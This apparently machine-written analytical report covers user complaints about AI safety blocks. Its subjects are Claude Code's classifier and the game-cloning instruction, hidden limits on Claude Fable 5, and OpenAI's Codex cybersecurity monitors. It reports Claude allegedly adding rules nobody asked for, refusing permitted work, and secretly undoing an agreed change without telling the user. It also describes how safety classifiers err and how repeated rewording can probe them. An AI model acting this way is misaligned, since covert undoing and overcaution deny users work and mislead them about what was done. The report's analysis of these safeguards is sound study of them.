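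Anthropic was nevertheless fixing related bugs. Its *Changelog* (2026), which lists the changes in each version of Claude Code, includes a fix on March 13, the day before the analysis, for names that disappeared after a user resumed a copied or continued conversation. Three more fixes for lost names followed on April 14, 15 and 16. The April 15 fix is closest to the reported bug. It stopped /resume from sometimes showing a conversation's first prompt instead of its name if the conversation was still running or had ended abnormally.

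That was 97 days after the first report. None of these entries cites an issue number, so users cannot tell whether their diagnoses helped or Anthropic found the faults independently, or whether the fix covers the fault they described. With an issue number, they would know which fault to retest.

### The case for automation

The best argument for the scripts is the number of reports. If employees spent five minutes reading each of 2,000 issues a week, that would take about 167 hours, or the full working time of four people, before anyone tried to reproduce a bug. If bots made 71% of the closures, the tracker without them would have had about 25,000 open issues in March instead of 6,000, unless staff had closed the rest by hand. Engineers would have struggled to find anything in a list that long. Labels also let them search for particular kinds of problem, and links between similar issues can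 show that many people have the same problem.

azkore accepts that a tracker of this size needs automation, but argues that volume cannot explain why 12 issues with detailed diagnoses went unanswered for two months. That is only partly convincing. The 12 were a tiny fraction of the 32,769 issues, and an engineer had to find them before recognizing their quality. But the models already read every new issue, and could in principle flag those that contain a reproducible cause or a working patch. Their public instructions do not ask them to flag even critical bugs for a person, although Anthropic may do this internally.

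Some reports clearly reach people who act on them. Anthropic changed its closing script in response to issue #16497, and users' posts helped it fix Claude Code's quality problems that spring. The evidence doesn't support a harsher judgment from the analysis, quoted in the article with the slightly different counts, that the tracker is "a pressure valve that lets users feel heard without anyone actually listening".

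It is less clear how Anthropic selects those reports. Its notes on the scripts cover when an issue closes and what its author can do about it, but not who reads open issues or what makes one urgent. An author can therefore follow every rule and keep a report open for months without knowing whether anyone at the company has seen it.

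## Reports of false policy blocks in Claude Code, 2025 to 2026

When a safety classifier stops a request in Claude Code, the user sees an error message stating that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy". Programmers who got this message during ordinary work reported it on Claude Code's tracker. The technology news site The Register counted two or three such complaints a month in mid-2025 and more than 30 in April 2026, according to yurukusa's *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026). Its author is a Claude Code user who publishes free guides to the tool's failures and sells a monthly digest about them.

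Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 came out on April 16. Anthropic said it would use what it learned from the model's stricter cybersecurity checks to prepare for a broad release of models like Claude Mythos. It was holding Mythos back because of that model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic therefore had a reason to want reports of mistaken blocks.

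### What the count shows

The Register counted complaints on GitHub, not wrongly blocked requests, and such a count depends heavily on the search terms. SC Media's summary of the article, *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, doesn't give them. In rentierdigital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read*, a blogger who reviewed April's refusal reports estimated that there were hundreds, but traced them to the reminder Claude received with each file it opened, not to a classifier.

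At March's rate of about 2,000 new issues a week, 30 complaints are about 0.35% of a month's issues. The tracker had also grown a great deal since 2025. The dated issue numbers in a public registry that yurukusa maintains give a rough measure of that growth:

| Period | New numbers on the tracker | Policy complaints | Complaints per 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 1,200 to 1,900 a month | 2 to 3 a month | 1.1 to 2.5 |
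| April 2026 | About 12,000 | More than 30 | About 2.5 |
| May 18 to 27, 2026 | About 2,600 | More than 25 | About 10 |

Complaints about false policy blocks rose at least tenfold between mid-2025 and April 2026, to 30, while the tracker grew six- to tenfold. Their share of all reports may have stayed the same or more than doubled, so the rise is weak evidence that the classifier had become less accurate.

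The release of Opus 4.7 also can't explain all of April's complaints, because it came halfway through the month. On April 6, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code was blocking security researchers and that a developer known as Theo had gotten an error when he asked it to analyze its own source code. Axios described weeks of separate complaints that Opus 4.6 had become worse, including a widely shared GitHub post by a senior director at the chipmaker AMD. That publicity could have prompted more people to file issues.

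By yurukusa's count, more than 25 policy complaints appeared in ten days in May, even though fewer new issues were arriving each day than in April, so growth of the tracker does not explain the figures. Some complaints were about the single word "hi", and others were about harmless requests in Russian, Polish or Spanish. The fourfold rise in the share of policy complaints is only a rough indication, because The Register and yurukusa may have used different criteria, but it is stronger evidence of a real change in the classifier than April's total.

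The May count covers only open issues. A bot had grouped some of the complaints into three chains of duplicates, and scripts had probably closed others, so the full number was probably higher. The complaints had about 40 reactions in total, so at most about four could have had the ten thumbs-up that keep an issue from being closed for inactivity.

Even a precise share of reports would not be an error rate, because only Anthropic knows how many harmless requests the classifier checked.

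Reports of the opposite error also arrived in April. yurukusa's *Opus 4.7 Survival Guide* (2026) gives a count of more than 23 data loss incidents in 72 hours around the model's release, though it also covers ordinary bugs, such as an installer that could empty a user's configuration file.

### What an engineer could reproduce

*Claude opus 4.7* (2026), the complaint on Cursor's forum about changing a flag from true to false, gives numbered steps to reproduce the error: open any file in a project and ask the model to change a flag, reverse a test or write "Hello, world!". It adds that the same prompt failed more and more often. An engineer who followed these steps in an empty project would probably see no error, because the classifier also reads the conversation and the codebase, and the report contains neither. The most useful detail is the request ID, which might let Anthropic find the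 blocked exchange. The other details are unreliable, because the report gives the software version as "latest" and names two different models in the same field.

Another forum user's report, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, listed the exact version of every component, but its only step to reproduce the problem was "use opus 4.7".

According to clawdbytes' *Claude Code's Phantom Policy Blocks Are Frustrating Developers* (2026), Claude Code immediately returned the policy error when a user ran the update script for arkenfox, a public collection of Firefox privacy settings, with the option that only prints help text. An engineer can try to reproduce the error by downloading the same script and running the same command. If the error recurs in a new session, something in the script or its help text is setting off the classifier. If it doesn't, the engineer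 needs the earlier conversation to look for the cause.

SC Media's summary also mentions blocks on computational structural biology, the use of computers to study the shapes of proteins and other molecules. An engineer can easily tell that changing a flag is harmless, but even after reproducing a block on a protein task, they might have to ask a biologist whether the task could help someone make a toxin. A useful report would therefore describe the scientific task and its purpose as well as the error.

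False blocks are also hard to reproduce because, as yurukusa notes, the classifier can block a prompt once and allow the identical prompt on the next attempt. If the classifier blocked a harmless request 10% of the time, an engineer who tried it once would have a 90% chance of seeing no block. The engineer would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95).

Claude Code also hides some blocks from users. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a filter on the model's output stops a reply before the model has finished thinking or begun any text or action, Claude Code resends the request. The user sees an error only if the filter stops the second reply too. If the filter wrongly stopped 10% of replies at that stage, and the two attempts were independent, users would see an error only 1% of the time.

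Some claims of blocking fail under testing. In *I tried to reproduce the OpenClaw case in Claude Code*, Torchia withdrew an earlier post claiming that Claude Code refused to save code changes mentioning OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Torchia built a public repository with a small set of test cases and could not reproduce the block on version 2.1.126. The first post had treated a hypothesis as established, so the correction was warranted. Some users may still have encountered the block, since Anthropic can change its filters without releasing a new version of Claude Code.

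### Sessions that stayed blocked

In June 2026, users reported that after a single block, Claude Code could refuse every later message in the session, even "hi". yurukusa's *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"* cites four of these reports, with issue numbers between #65846 and #65873. At that spring's filing rate, issues numbered so closely would have arrived within a few hours. One person may have filed more than one of them, but the timing suggests a sudden fault rather than a gradual increase in complaints.

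The blocks probably persist because Claude Code sends the earlier conversation with each new message. In the guide dated June 3, yurukusa argues that security-related text accumulates until it triggers the classifier, and that every later message then fails because it includes the same text. In issue #61185, a system administrator had displayed a 17,000-line blocklist. In #64405, the user was installing firmware on circuit boards, which involves many terms also used in discussions of hacking.

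A case in Cursor's thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"* fits this explanation. The user who got through by explaining the project's purpose had been blocked repeatedly when replying "Go ahead." to a plan that Opus 4.7 had proposed. The project analyzed surveillance camera footage, and its files included an old prompt about using one bias to fight another.

Accumulated vocabulary does not explain every report. The June blocks also occurred during routine database edits and a simple Git command, and yurukusa wrote on a later page that rephrasing will not help. An engineer could narrow down the cause by sending the blocked message in a new session, and then in an empty project. If it passes in the new session, the old conversation contained the trigger. If it passes only in the empty project, the trigger is in the original project's files or saved instructions. If it fails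 in both, the fault is probably with the account or Anthropic's servers. Each test needs several attempts because the classifier's results vary.

Users of the programming language Zig came up with part of this test themselves. In *Someone using Claude Code with Zig getting blocked?*, a poster on the language's forum wondered whether Anthropic was blocking Zig deliberately. Someone suggested trying a new Zig project in an empty repository and running Claude Code outside the code editor. The forum was a reasonable place to find out whether other Zig users had the same problem, but a poor place to reach Anthropic.

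Persistent blocks also make a low error rate more disruptive. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, and its mistakes are independent, a session of 200 requests has an 18% chance of at least one false block. That is a brief interruption if later messages go through normally, but if they don't, the user has to start again and pay for the model to reread the project. yurukusa advises users to note the request ID of each block and ask Anthropic to refund those costs.

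### Complaints that went to Cursor

People who used Claude through Cursor often complained to Cursor, whose staff could recognize mistaken blocks but not fix them. In the thread *Getting request violated model provider acceptance policy*, a user reported that a request for a list of words had been blocked. A Cursor employee called the prompt totally harmless and the block a false positive. The employee suggested trying again, rephrasing, or switching to another company's model, and said the failed request would not count toward the user's allowance.

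Other users got similar advice. A user in *Latest upgrade / Request blocked by Anthropic / Linux 3.4.20* was told that Anthropic's support team might be able to explain the block. A commenter in *We are unable to complete this request* recalled someone whose game had apparently triggered the filter with words such as "explode" and "destroy". In the main thread about Opus 4.7, the employee recommended Opus 4.6, GPT-5 or Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

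Switching models got people back to work and also removed their reason to pursue the complaint. Several users had posted request IDs in the main thread, but the employee did not offer to pass them to Anthropic. One user in that thread objected to rephrasing because each new attempt could use up credits.

The Cyber Verification Program was the only one of these options that could change how Anthropic's filter treated a user, but it did not suit most of the people complaining, because someone building a web calculator, for example, has no security work to show. Applicants with a better case had trouble too. SC Media's summary mentions a user whose approved exemption had no effect when they used Claude through the API, the interface for other software. An engineer could check for that fault without seeing the user's conversation by sending the same permitted request through the API and through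 Anthropic's own products. yurukusa wrote in June that the program often rejected individual developers automatically.

Some security researchers objected to the blocks themselves. Tim Becker, quoted by PiunikaWeb, argued that serious attackers run their own models and would not reveal a valuable, unknown flaw by asking Anthropic's models about it, so the blocks mainly affect defenders. This is plausible for the most skilled attackers but less convincing for people who need a strong model's help to carry out an attack. Those people are a large part of the reason for having a filter.

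In issue #64287, a user asked Anthropic for a private way to report false positives. Private reports could include code that people would not post in public. Claude Code's /feedback command already provides some of this, but yurukusa found that it was missing from some versions of the product.

There is little sign that the complaints about Opus 4.7 led Anthropic to adjust its cybersecurity classifier. By May 28, no one from Anthropic had commented on the complaints in yurukusa's registry. In August, Anthropic substantially loosened a different classifier, the biology filter on Claude Fable 5. The company may have used the Claude Code reports internally without saying so.

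### The game projects refused in October

In late October 2026, Claude Code began refusing some work on video games, this time because of an instruction, not a classifier. A YouTuber posted the instruction's text on X, and Parreno (2026) reproduced it in *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations*. The instruction allowed original games, including those in an existing genre or based on the user's own designs. It prohibited recreating a specific existing game, "even if it is renamed or called original".

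Anthropic had sent the instruction from its servers around October 27 through a setting called tengu_heron_brook. According to yurukusa's registry, Claude Code checks this setting every 60 seconds and adds any text it contains to the system prompt. Users had discovered the setting in May and reported it in issue #62061. Anthropic replied the same day, confirming that it sometimes experimented with the system prompt this way and giving users two ways to opt out. The YouTuber's claim that nobody could turn off the game rule may therefore have been wrong, unless Anthropic had removed those options by October.

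The owner of Conflict Simulations LLC filed issue #106167 on October 30. The company makes personalized digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games, and Claude Code had started refusing the work. As Constantin reported, Anthropic had not announced a rule, and there was none in Claude Code's changelog. Anthropic's support bot told the owner that the policy applied to all customers without exception. Both of the owner's support tickets later went to human staff, and the owner also filed an appeal. In the issue, the owner asked Anthropic to target actual copyright infringement and to give professionals a way to verify themselves.

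An update to the issue made the cause less clear. Claude had kept working on the games after the rule reportedly arrived, and refused only after the developer asked it to check whether the rule affected the projects. The refusals then continued in new sessions on the same code. A commenter suggested that the project's saved memory or Git history now contained the refusal, and the developer planned to clear it. If the commenter was right, an engineer with a fresh copy of the game might not be able to reproduce the refusals.

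It is also uncertain whether the refusal was a mistake. Another commenter argued that unless the work was for the rights holders, it was no different from any other reverse-engineered port. The objection is serious because buying a board game does not include buying the copyright in its artwork and text. The developer described the work as a commission for "a game's owner", which could mean the owner of a copy or of the rights. If the clients only owned copies, Claude Code may have applied the rule as Anthropic intended, in which case the developer's disagreement was with the policy itself.

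Anthropic first confirmed the rule on X, where Addy Osmani, a member of its technical staff, replied to a post about it. He said the company had added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt for the model Opus 5.5 because using Claude to infringe intellectual property violates its usage policy. *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*, in Tom's Hardware, quoted the reply, in which Osmani also said that original games should still work. *Claude Code Now Blocks Replication of Existing Games* (Blake, 2026) reported that Osmani invited developers to contact him if Claude Code wrongly refused an original project. People who followed only the tracker or the changelog could easily have missed both the explanation and the invitation.

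Other complaints became mixed up with this one. Constantin found that Claude Code's cybersecurity checks had flagged one developer's anti-cheat code and another's security review of their own game. People using Claude for reverse engineering reported blocks on tasks such as analyzing Windows crash records. Anthropic did not confirm that these blocks were related to the game rule, and removing the two sentences would not have fixed a fault in a classifier.

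By November 5, Anthropic had changed its rule on game cloning. When someone asks for a copy of an existing game, Claude now offers to build an original one in the same genre, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* in Tom's Hardware. Osmani acknowledged that Claude Code had been "pushing back on game projects it should have just built".

This is much clearer evidence that Anthropic responded to complaints than anything in the Opus 4.7 case, and the change came at most about nine days after the rule arrived. The complaints had reached Anthropic through X, GitHub, the press and perhaps messages to Osmani, so nobody outside the company can tell how much issue #106167 contributed. Anthropic also only had to rewrite a short instruction, not adjust a classifier. The change helped people whose original games Claude Code had mistaken for copies, but it did little for the owner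 of Conflict Simulations, whose clients wanted the games they already had.

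## Claude Fable 5 and restrictions that users could not see

The programmers whose work Opus 4.7 blocked in April 2026 at least got an error message. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with some safeguards that notified users and others that took effect without their knowledge.

The visible safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing one. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), classifiers passed requests in these areas to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to tell users every time this happened. The company made the classifiers broad so that it could release the model sooner. Most requests about biology or chemistry went to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones.

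The hidden safeguards applied to work on frontier language models, the most capable kind. They made Fable 5 less effective at tasks such as designing AI chips or building the software for a model's first and largest stage of training. The launch post did not mention the safeguards, but Anthropic described them in the model's 319-page safety report, called a system card. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced the passage the next day.

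Fable 5 still answered these requests itself. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, quotes Anthropic's listed methods for weakening the answers. Anthropic could change the prompt, use steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or fine-tune only a small number of the model's parameters. The company worried about speeding up developers whose safety measures might be weaker than its own. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models.

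Anthropic's launch figure for how often the safeguards intervened, under 5% of sessions, refers to visible fallbacks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* (2026) repeats an estimate from the original system card that the hidden limits affected about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Hidden limits involved no fallback, so a session with only a hidden limit would not have counted toward the launch figure.

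### Why users could not report a hidden limit

A user who sees a fallback notice knows which request triggered it and can report a false positive, but a user who gets a deliberately weakened answer sees only a poor answer. Suppose a student asks Fable 5 to help test a new way of training a small language model, and a hidden safeguard misclassifies this as frontier work. The test goes badly, the student concludes that the idea was wrong, and any complaint will be about the quality of the code.

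This can badly distort a developer's view. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million requests a day, a visible classifier made about 10,000 mistakes a day, which led to ten reports a day. Suppose a hidden safeguard on the same service makes only 1,000 mistakes a day. If 1% of the people affected realize that a safeguard was involved, and one in 1,000 of those reports it, the developer will get one report every 100 days on average. The hidden safeguard makes a tenth as many mistakes but produces a thousandth as many reports.

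Anthropic could search its own records for mistakes. It keeps all traffic on models of Fable 5's class for 30 days, partly to identify and reduce false positives. But those records may not show why a user made a request, or that a weakened answer ruined an experiment.

Visibility also matters to people who test models. On a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, as *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks that it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If every task counted equally, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them:

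(22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6) = 15%.

The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap is not an exact measure of how much the fallback reduced performance. But if the restriction had been hidden, testers would have had only the overall score and could have mistaken the safeguard's effect for a weakness in the model.

### Anthropic's reversal

On June 10, Willison shared a post by Jonathon Ready that drew attention to the hidden safeguards. The same day, Ethan Caballero wrote on X that he had never seen AI researchers react so angrily. Critics also called the restriction monopolistic, because it affected people building models that could compete with Anthropic's. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the visible filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and said the hidden limits were the damaging part.

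Anthropic changed course within about two days. In a statement to WIRED, quoted by Willison (2026) on June 11, the company apologized and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff." The ClaudeDevs account on X announced that, starting that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also revised its *System Card* (2026) that day to promise that users of Claude's apps would see which model had handled their request. On the API, Anthropic would block the request by default and return a reason with a category, which other software could record or use to try a different model. A developer can use the category and the time of the request to report a specific mistake.

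The restriction itself remained, though Willison wanted Anthropic to abandon it. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop others from using Fable 5 to develop frontier models, even if some of those reasons were competitive. Making the blocks visible lets people show which work the restriction affects, but it does not settle this disagreement.

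Users had little time to try the new arrangement. On June 12, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a US export control directive.

### Probing and false positives

ClaudeDevs said Anthropic had originally chosen an invisible safeguard because it could be aimed more narrowly and released quickly "with very few false positives". A visible safeguard, ClaudeDevs explained, has to be robust because people can probe it, and that takes time to get right.

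For example, if each rewording of a prohibited request has an independent 2% chance of getting past a classifier, someone who sees every block can keep trying and has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). To reduce that to 10%, the developer must cut the chance per attempt to about 0.2%. The simplest way is to flag anything that resembles a prohibited request, which also catches more harmless requests. With a hidden safeguard, the person can't easily tell which of the 50 attempts worked.

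This advantage is real but smallest against the people Anthropic was most concerned about. A company that builds frontier models can run the code it receives, measure the results and give the same task to several other models. A student usually can't afford to. Secrecy would therefore slow a well-equipped competitor and leave many innocent users unable to discover a mistake. Outsiders also couldn't check the claim that there were very few false positives.

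If Anthropic's argument is right, making the safeguard visible should have led to a broader classifier and more mistakes. But Anthropic's revised description of the safeguard still called the classifier narrowly targeted and gave no new figure for how often it triggered, so the effect of visibility on the number of mistakes is unknown.

More is known about biology, where the fallbacks were visible from the start. The August update that cut them by about 85% came 59 days after the launch. To prepare it, Anthropic rewrote the rules for which content the classifier should restrict, describing harmless uses in detail. It then asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, prepared new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.

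People asking about lab results, symptoms or school biology should now see far fewer fallbacks. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still go to a less capable model, now Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research unless users get special access. The 85% figure counts all biology fallbacks, not just mistaken ones. Anthropic said the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but did not publish the share it missed.

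The improvement is also weak evidence about the value of user reports, because Anthropic had intentionally blocked almost all biology requests at launch and knew that many of them were harmless. Reports could have helped it decide which uses to allow first, but it didn't need them to discover the problem.

AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, a summary of press coverage, describes other safeguards that became stricter after Anthropic restored access, including new restrictions on high-risk coding and cybersecurity requests. It cites a benchmark on which Fable 5 scored about ten points lower than in June. The score alone can't show how many of the diverted requests were harmless.

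### The November complaints

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions on November 9. On November 24, Pietro Schirano, whose LinkedIn profile mentions contract work for Anthropic, wrote on X that Claude models tried to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". He had built a tool that sent such work to other companies' models.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude als Saboteur?*, describes how another user, a developer called Astropulse, compared a model that Claude had worked on for 24,000 training steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. Astropulse also had Gemini review other projects, and Gemini reported "active decisions" to slow down the developer's tools. A discussion on Hacker News received more than 600 points.

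Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper AI, complained that Claude had secretly added rules to ignore users' stated preferences about skin tone and had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. He published logs that he said showed Claude agreeing to a change and later removing it without reporting the removal.

Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied to Schirano on November 25 that the company does not "degrade answers about AI research at serving time", meaning when the model responds to a user. He added that Anthropic had limited some AI research skills during Fable 5.2's training, such as kernel work, which involves writing low-level code that runs efficiently on AI chips. The limits made the model about as capable as Opus 5.5 in these areas.

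Two days later, Arbus wrote that Anthropic had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He thought some reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it made for itself during a long task. He advised users to ask Claude to review and remove those rules, and said Anthropic was working on the problem. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, he also said that models without the training limits behaved this way. If so, those limits can't be the only cause of the behavior.

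The training limits are public, but users can't tell when they affect an answer. No classifier intervenes when Fable 5.2 gives a weaker answer about kernels, so no notice appears. Users also have no individual false positive to report, because the limits apply to everyone, whatever their purpose.

Overcaution is also hard to see, as in Kozloski's logs. Some people on X objected to his product, and whether Claude should have helped with those features is debatable. But Claude could have declined openly. If it agreed to the work and then secretly undid it, that was a failure even if its objection was reasonable.

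### Telling a limit from a mistake

Several users treated Claude's admissions as proof. The software developer Drew Breunig objected that questioning a model proves nothing, because models almost always apologize after a long and disappointing session, even when they made the right choice. Gemini's review is not much better evidence, because it can identify code that makes a tool slow but not why Claude wrote it.

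Controlled comparisons would be more informative:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden limit while the model responds | Describe the same task with and without terms that suggest frontier AI work | Answers are worse only when those terms appear |
| Skill limited in training | Compare Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5 on kernel work and on other programming | Fable 5.2 leads only on the other programming |
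| Classifier set too strictly | Send a harmless request several times and check for notices or refusal reasons | Notices appear on harmless work |
| Overcaution | Remove the rules that Claude made for itself, then repeat the task | The problem disappears |
| Ordinary mistake | Compare AI research with equally difficult work in other fields | Errors are about as common in both |

Each test needs many attempts. Suppose Claude normally fails at 30% of training tasks and a hidden limit raises that to 45%. A tester would need about 160 attempts with the limit and 160 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Astropulse's comparison had only one model on each side, and the two differed in the number of training steps and perhaps in many other choices, so something other than a hidden limit could explain the result.

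Ordinary failure may be common. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests described in Anthropic's system card. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model, so its users may encounter similar behavior. The figure does not show whether the model quit because of the training limits, overcaution or a lack of skill.

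Tests like these can show that a weakness is confined to one topic, but not that anyone intended it. In June, Anthropic's system card proved intent. In November, Arbus's statement showed that the company had deliberately limited some research skills, but not that it had caused the problems in Schirano's or Kozloski's projects. Anthropic could help settle the matter by publishing Fable 5.2's results on research tasks with and without the training limits, and by checking its records of the disputed sessions for any intervention.

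### Which channel moved Anthropic

In June, Anthropic apologized through WIRED and explained its decision on X. The revised system card's list of changes links to a ClaudeDevs post on X. Public criticism therefore most likely caused the reversal, and there is no comparable sign that issues on Claude Code's tracker contributed.

This does not mean that the tracker failed. People learned about the hidden safeguards from the system card, and they objected to the policy itself, which did not require an example of a mistaken restriction. If Anthropic had left the passage out, there might have been no protest. Anthropic could also reverse the policy quickly by replacing the hidden limits with a fallback it already used for other topics, whereas correcting the biology classifier took much longer.

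In November, Anthropic again responded on X, where Arbus invited Schirano to call him. The two continued in private, so other users could not see whether they found a cause. By November 28, Cornelißen had found no official company statement beyond Arbus's posts. Old screenshots of the June system card were still circulating, and the EconoTimes article of November 27 presented the abandoned safeguards as current. Users had to work out from posts and press reports which restrictions still applied.

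## Codex's cybersecurity checks and the July 2026 rollback

Four months before Anthropic released Fable 5 with hidden limits, some users of OpenAI's Codex were getting answers from a weaker model than the one they had chosen, often without being told. Cybersecurity checks introduced with GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026 caused the switch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning it might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended systems. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but could not rule it out.

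### How the checks worked

OpenAI divided security work into three categories. It allowed low-risk work that attackers could conceivably misuse, restricted high-risk work such as complex exploits and large-scale scanning, and prohibited harmful actions such as stealing credentials from other people's systems.

A two-stage monitor applied these categories to prompts, answers and the agent's actions. A fast classifier first checked whether the content concerned cybersecurity. If it did, a slower reasoning model assigned it to a category. OpenAI could then send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, count a strike against the account, or have an expert review it.

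The second stage made many mistakes on difficult material. OpenAI tested it on borderline cases and on jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. It caught 88.8% of the model responses it should have flagged, but only 24.1% of its flags on responses were correct. At those rates, if a test contained 1,000 restricted responses, the monitor would catch 888 of them and wrongly flag about 2,800 others (888 / 0.241 − 888). It caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have flagged, and 37.1% of its flags on prompts were correct. The share of correct flags could be higher or lower in ordinary traffic, which contains more obviously harmless requests but also far fewer restricted ones.

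OpenAI accepted these mistakes to catch more dangerous requests. But its system card also lists false positives as a safety risk, because they add to the reviewers' workload and can delay the discovery of real attackers. A user who reports a mistaken flag may therefore also help OpenAI find attackers.

The monitor also missed some content that it should have blocked. Testers recruited by OpenAI spent 2,151 hours looking for such content, and experts confirmed 132 examples.

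### The switch in the logs

On February 12, a Codex subscriber noticed that the tool had become much slower that afternoon and felt different. They turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had produced a response. They described this in the Hacker News thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* and linked to issue #11561 on Codex's public tracker. Most versions of Codex didn't yet show when the model had been switched, so people who didn't suspect a switch had little reason to check.

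Slowness alone would have been poor evidence because it can have other causes. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user found the new model about three times as slow as the previous one and wondered whether launch-day demand was responsible. The log entry was much better evidence because it included the model's name, the time and a response ID.

Users soon shared the explanation that a bug had flagged people who should have passed the checks, and that OpenAI had fixed it. OpenAI's system card and help page for the checks don't mention such a bug or how many people it affected. On the help page, OpenAI says only that it expected the checks to affect "a very small portion of traffic". The subscriber also reported that the switch had come back after they verified their identity. That could have happened before the fix, or the bug may not have been the only cause.

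### From accounts to requests

OpenAI's promised notices were to link to Trusted Access for Cyber, a program in which users could verify their identity to regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex. One forum poster complained that OpenAI was using false triggers to take away access people already had. The objection has some force, since users whom the monitor flagged by mistake had to provide identification to restore their access. OpenAI acknowledged that the program would not suit everyone and planned to judge individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases.

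The difference matters most to people who use Codex heavily. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless sessions, and an account loses access to the better model after three flags in a month. If the mistakes are independent, someone with 20 sessions a month has less than a 1% chance of losing access, while someone with 100 has a 32% chance. With checks on individual requests, both would have trouble in 2% of their sessions and could use the better model the rest of the time.

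By summer, OpenAI had made part of this change. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, an OpenAI help page from July, describes an extra automated check that can delay a response. The user may not see a response that fails the check. The page adds that a notice does not necessarily mean the user broke the rules. An earlier copy from June says these notices depend on the request and on "recent activity" in the account, so OpenAI was still considering a user's history. That copy also says users can choose to retry with a faster, less capable model.

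The API still has penalties for whole accounts. According to OpenAI's November documentation, *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI can temporarily revoke access to a model when suspicious activity passes a threshold. Customers who want access back before seven days have passed must contact support. If a company hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, one person's requests can cause the whole organization to lose access.

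In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards could mistakenly slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security. In ChatGPT and Codex, users may get a chance to review the flagged action, but a task running through the API stops. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI conceded that the safeguards caused more friction than it wanted and said it would adjust them.

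Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists an October 29 version of Codex that explains safety blocks more clearly and offers a choice of safer follow-up prompts. The explanations make it easier to write a specific complaint, but the suggested prompts may make complaining seem unnecessary.

### What verification can fix

OpenAI now calls its trusted access program Daybreak and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue is for defensive work, such as analyzing malware and checking patches. Red also covers authorized attacks on a company's own systems and gives access to specialized models. Individuals applying for Blue need a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key, and must then verify their identity. Approval is not automatic, and approved users still get the standard safeguards in the Codex app until they turn Daybreak on.

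Blue doesn't loosen the safeguards on the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Red does, but individuals can't apply for it. Verification therefore helps a freelance programmer whose harmless work triggers a check on GPT-6.2 Astra only if they move to an older model.

Blue makes little difference to the most sensitive requests, even on the models it covers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports how often the company's models completed requests for things such as exploit chains and login bypasses. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while the specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue isn't meant to allow most of these requests, so the test does not measure how much it helps someone reviewing their own code.

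Verification can also go wrong. In issue #22988 on Codex's tracker, a paying user reported that false flags were blocking the verification process too. In a separate case, OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologized and asked those users to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

### Private feedback and public issues

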